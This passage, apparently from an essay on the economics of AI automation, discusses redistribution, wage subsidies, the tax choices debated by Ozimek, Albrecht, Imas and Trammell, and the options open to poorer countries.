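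Redistribution could also create jobs. In the example with owners and workers, suppose owners spend 10 percent of their income on human services, so that the labour share is 17 percent. If the government taxes a quarter of the owners' income and gives it to people who, like the workers, spend half of what they receive on human services, the labour share rises to 29 percent, not counting the transfers themselves. It rises only because the recipients spend more of each extra dollar on human services than the owners do. Hubmer's evidence does not contradict this, because he compared how households divided up their spending, and the owners in this example reinvest most of their income.

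Ozimek also wants to preserve work, which he thinks is good for people. He and his colleague Ben Glasner propose a wage subsidy. Suppose a family would pay a companion for their grandmother $12 an hour, but nobody will do it for less than $16. A subsidy of $4 an hour makes the job possible. If the family would pay only $1, the government has to provide $15, and the job is close to being a public programme. Ozimek's proposal therefore requires the preference for people to be strong enough to leave some demand for the subsidy to increase, but it need not be strong enough to support good wages without a subsidy. That condition is much easier to meet than the one Imas's argument requires.

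The choice of tax used to raise this money could affect wages. Albrecht argues that a tax on capital would hurt workers as long as production needs both workers and machines. If savers refuse to accept a lower return, they will invest less until pre-tax returns rise enough to offset the tax. Firms then have fewer machines, workers produce less, and wages fall. He mentions that governments could tax consumption or land instead. A consumption tax would avoid discouraging investment in this way, though owners who consume little would pay little of it for a long time.

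How the government distributes the money also matters. Imas fears that people who live on a monthly payment would depend on whoever was in power. He sees an advantage in giving everyone company shares, because people would own them, but a portfolio takes time to grow and the government might pick the wrong companies. A negative income tax, which tops up low incomes, would work as soon as it became law, but a later government could abolish it.

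Ozimek is right that "Spreading income around is a political challenge", but it may be the hardest part. Imas told Patel that a slow loss of good jobs could be worse politically than a sudden one, because governments act quickly only in an emergency. Patel, crediting Molly Kinder, also raised the possibility that AI will displace many workers while adding little to national income, which would leave less money to compensate them. Trammell thinks this could happen, but only if AI were just slightly cheaper than the people it replaced. He expects AI that could do so many jobs to make the economy much richer.

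Poorer countries have fewer options. Imas limits his argument to rich countries, where rising incomes could pay for more human services. A country that depends on exporting manufactured goods could lose its customers if rich countries automated their own factories, and its government could not tax the foreign owners of those machines. Trammell suggests that such countries should start buying shares in the global economy now, perhaps through a national investment fund, so that they receive some of the income from automation abroad.
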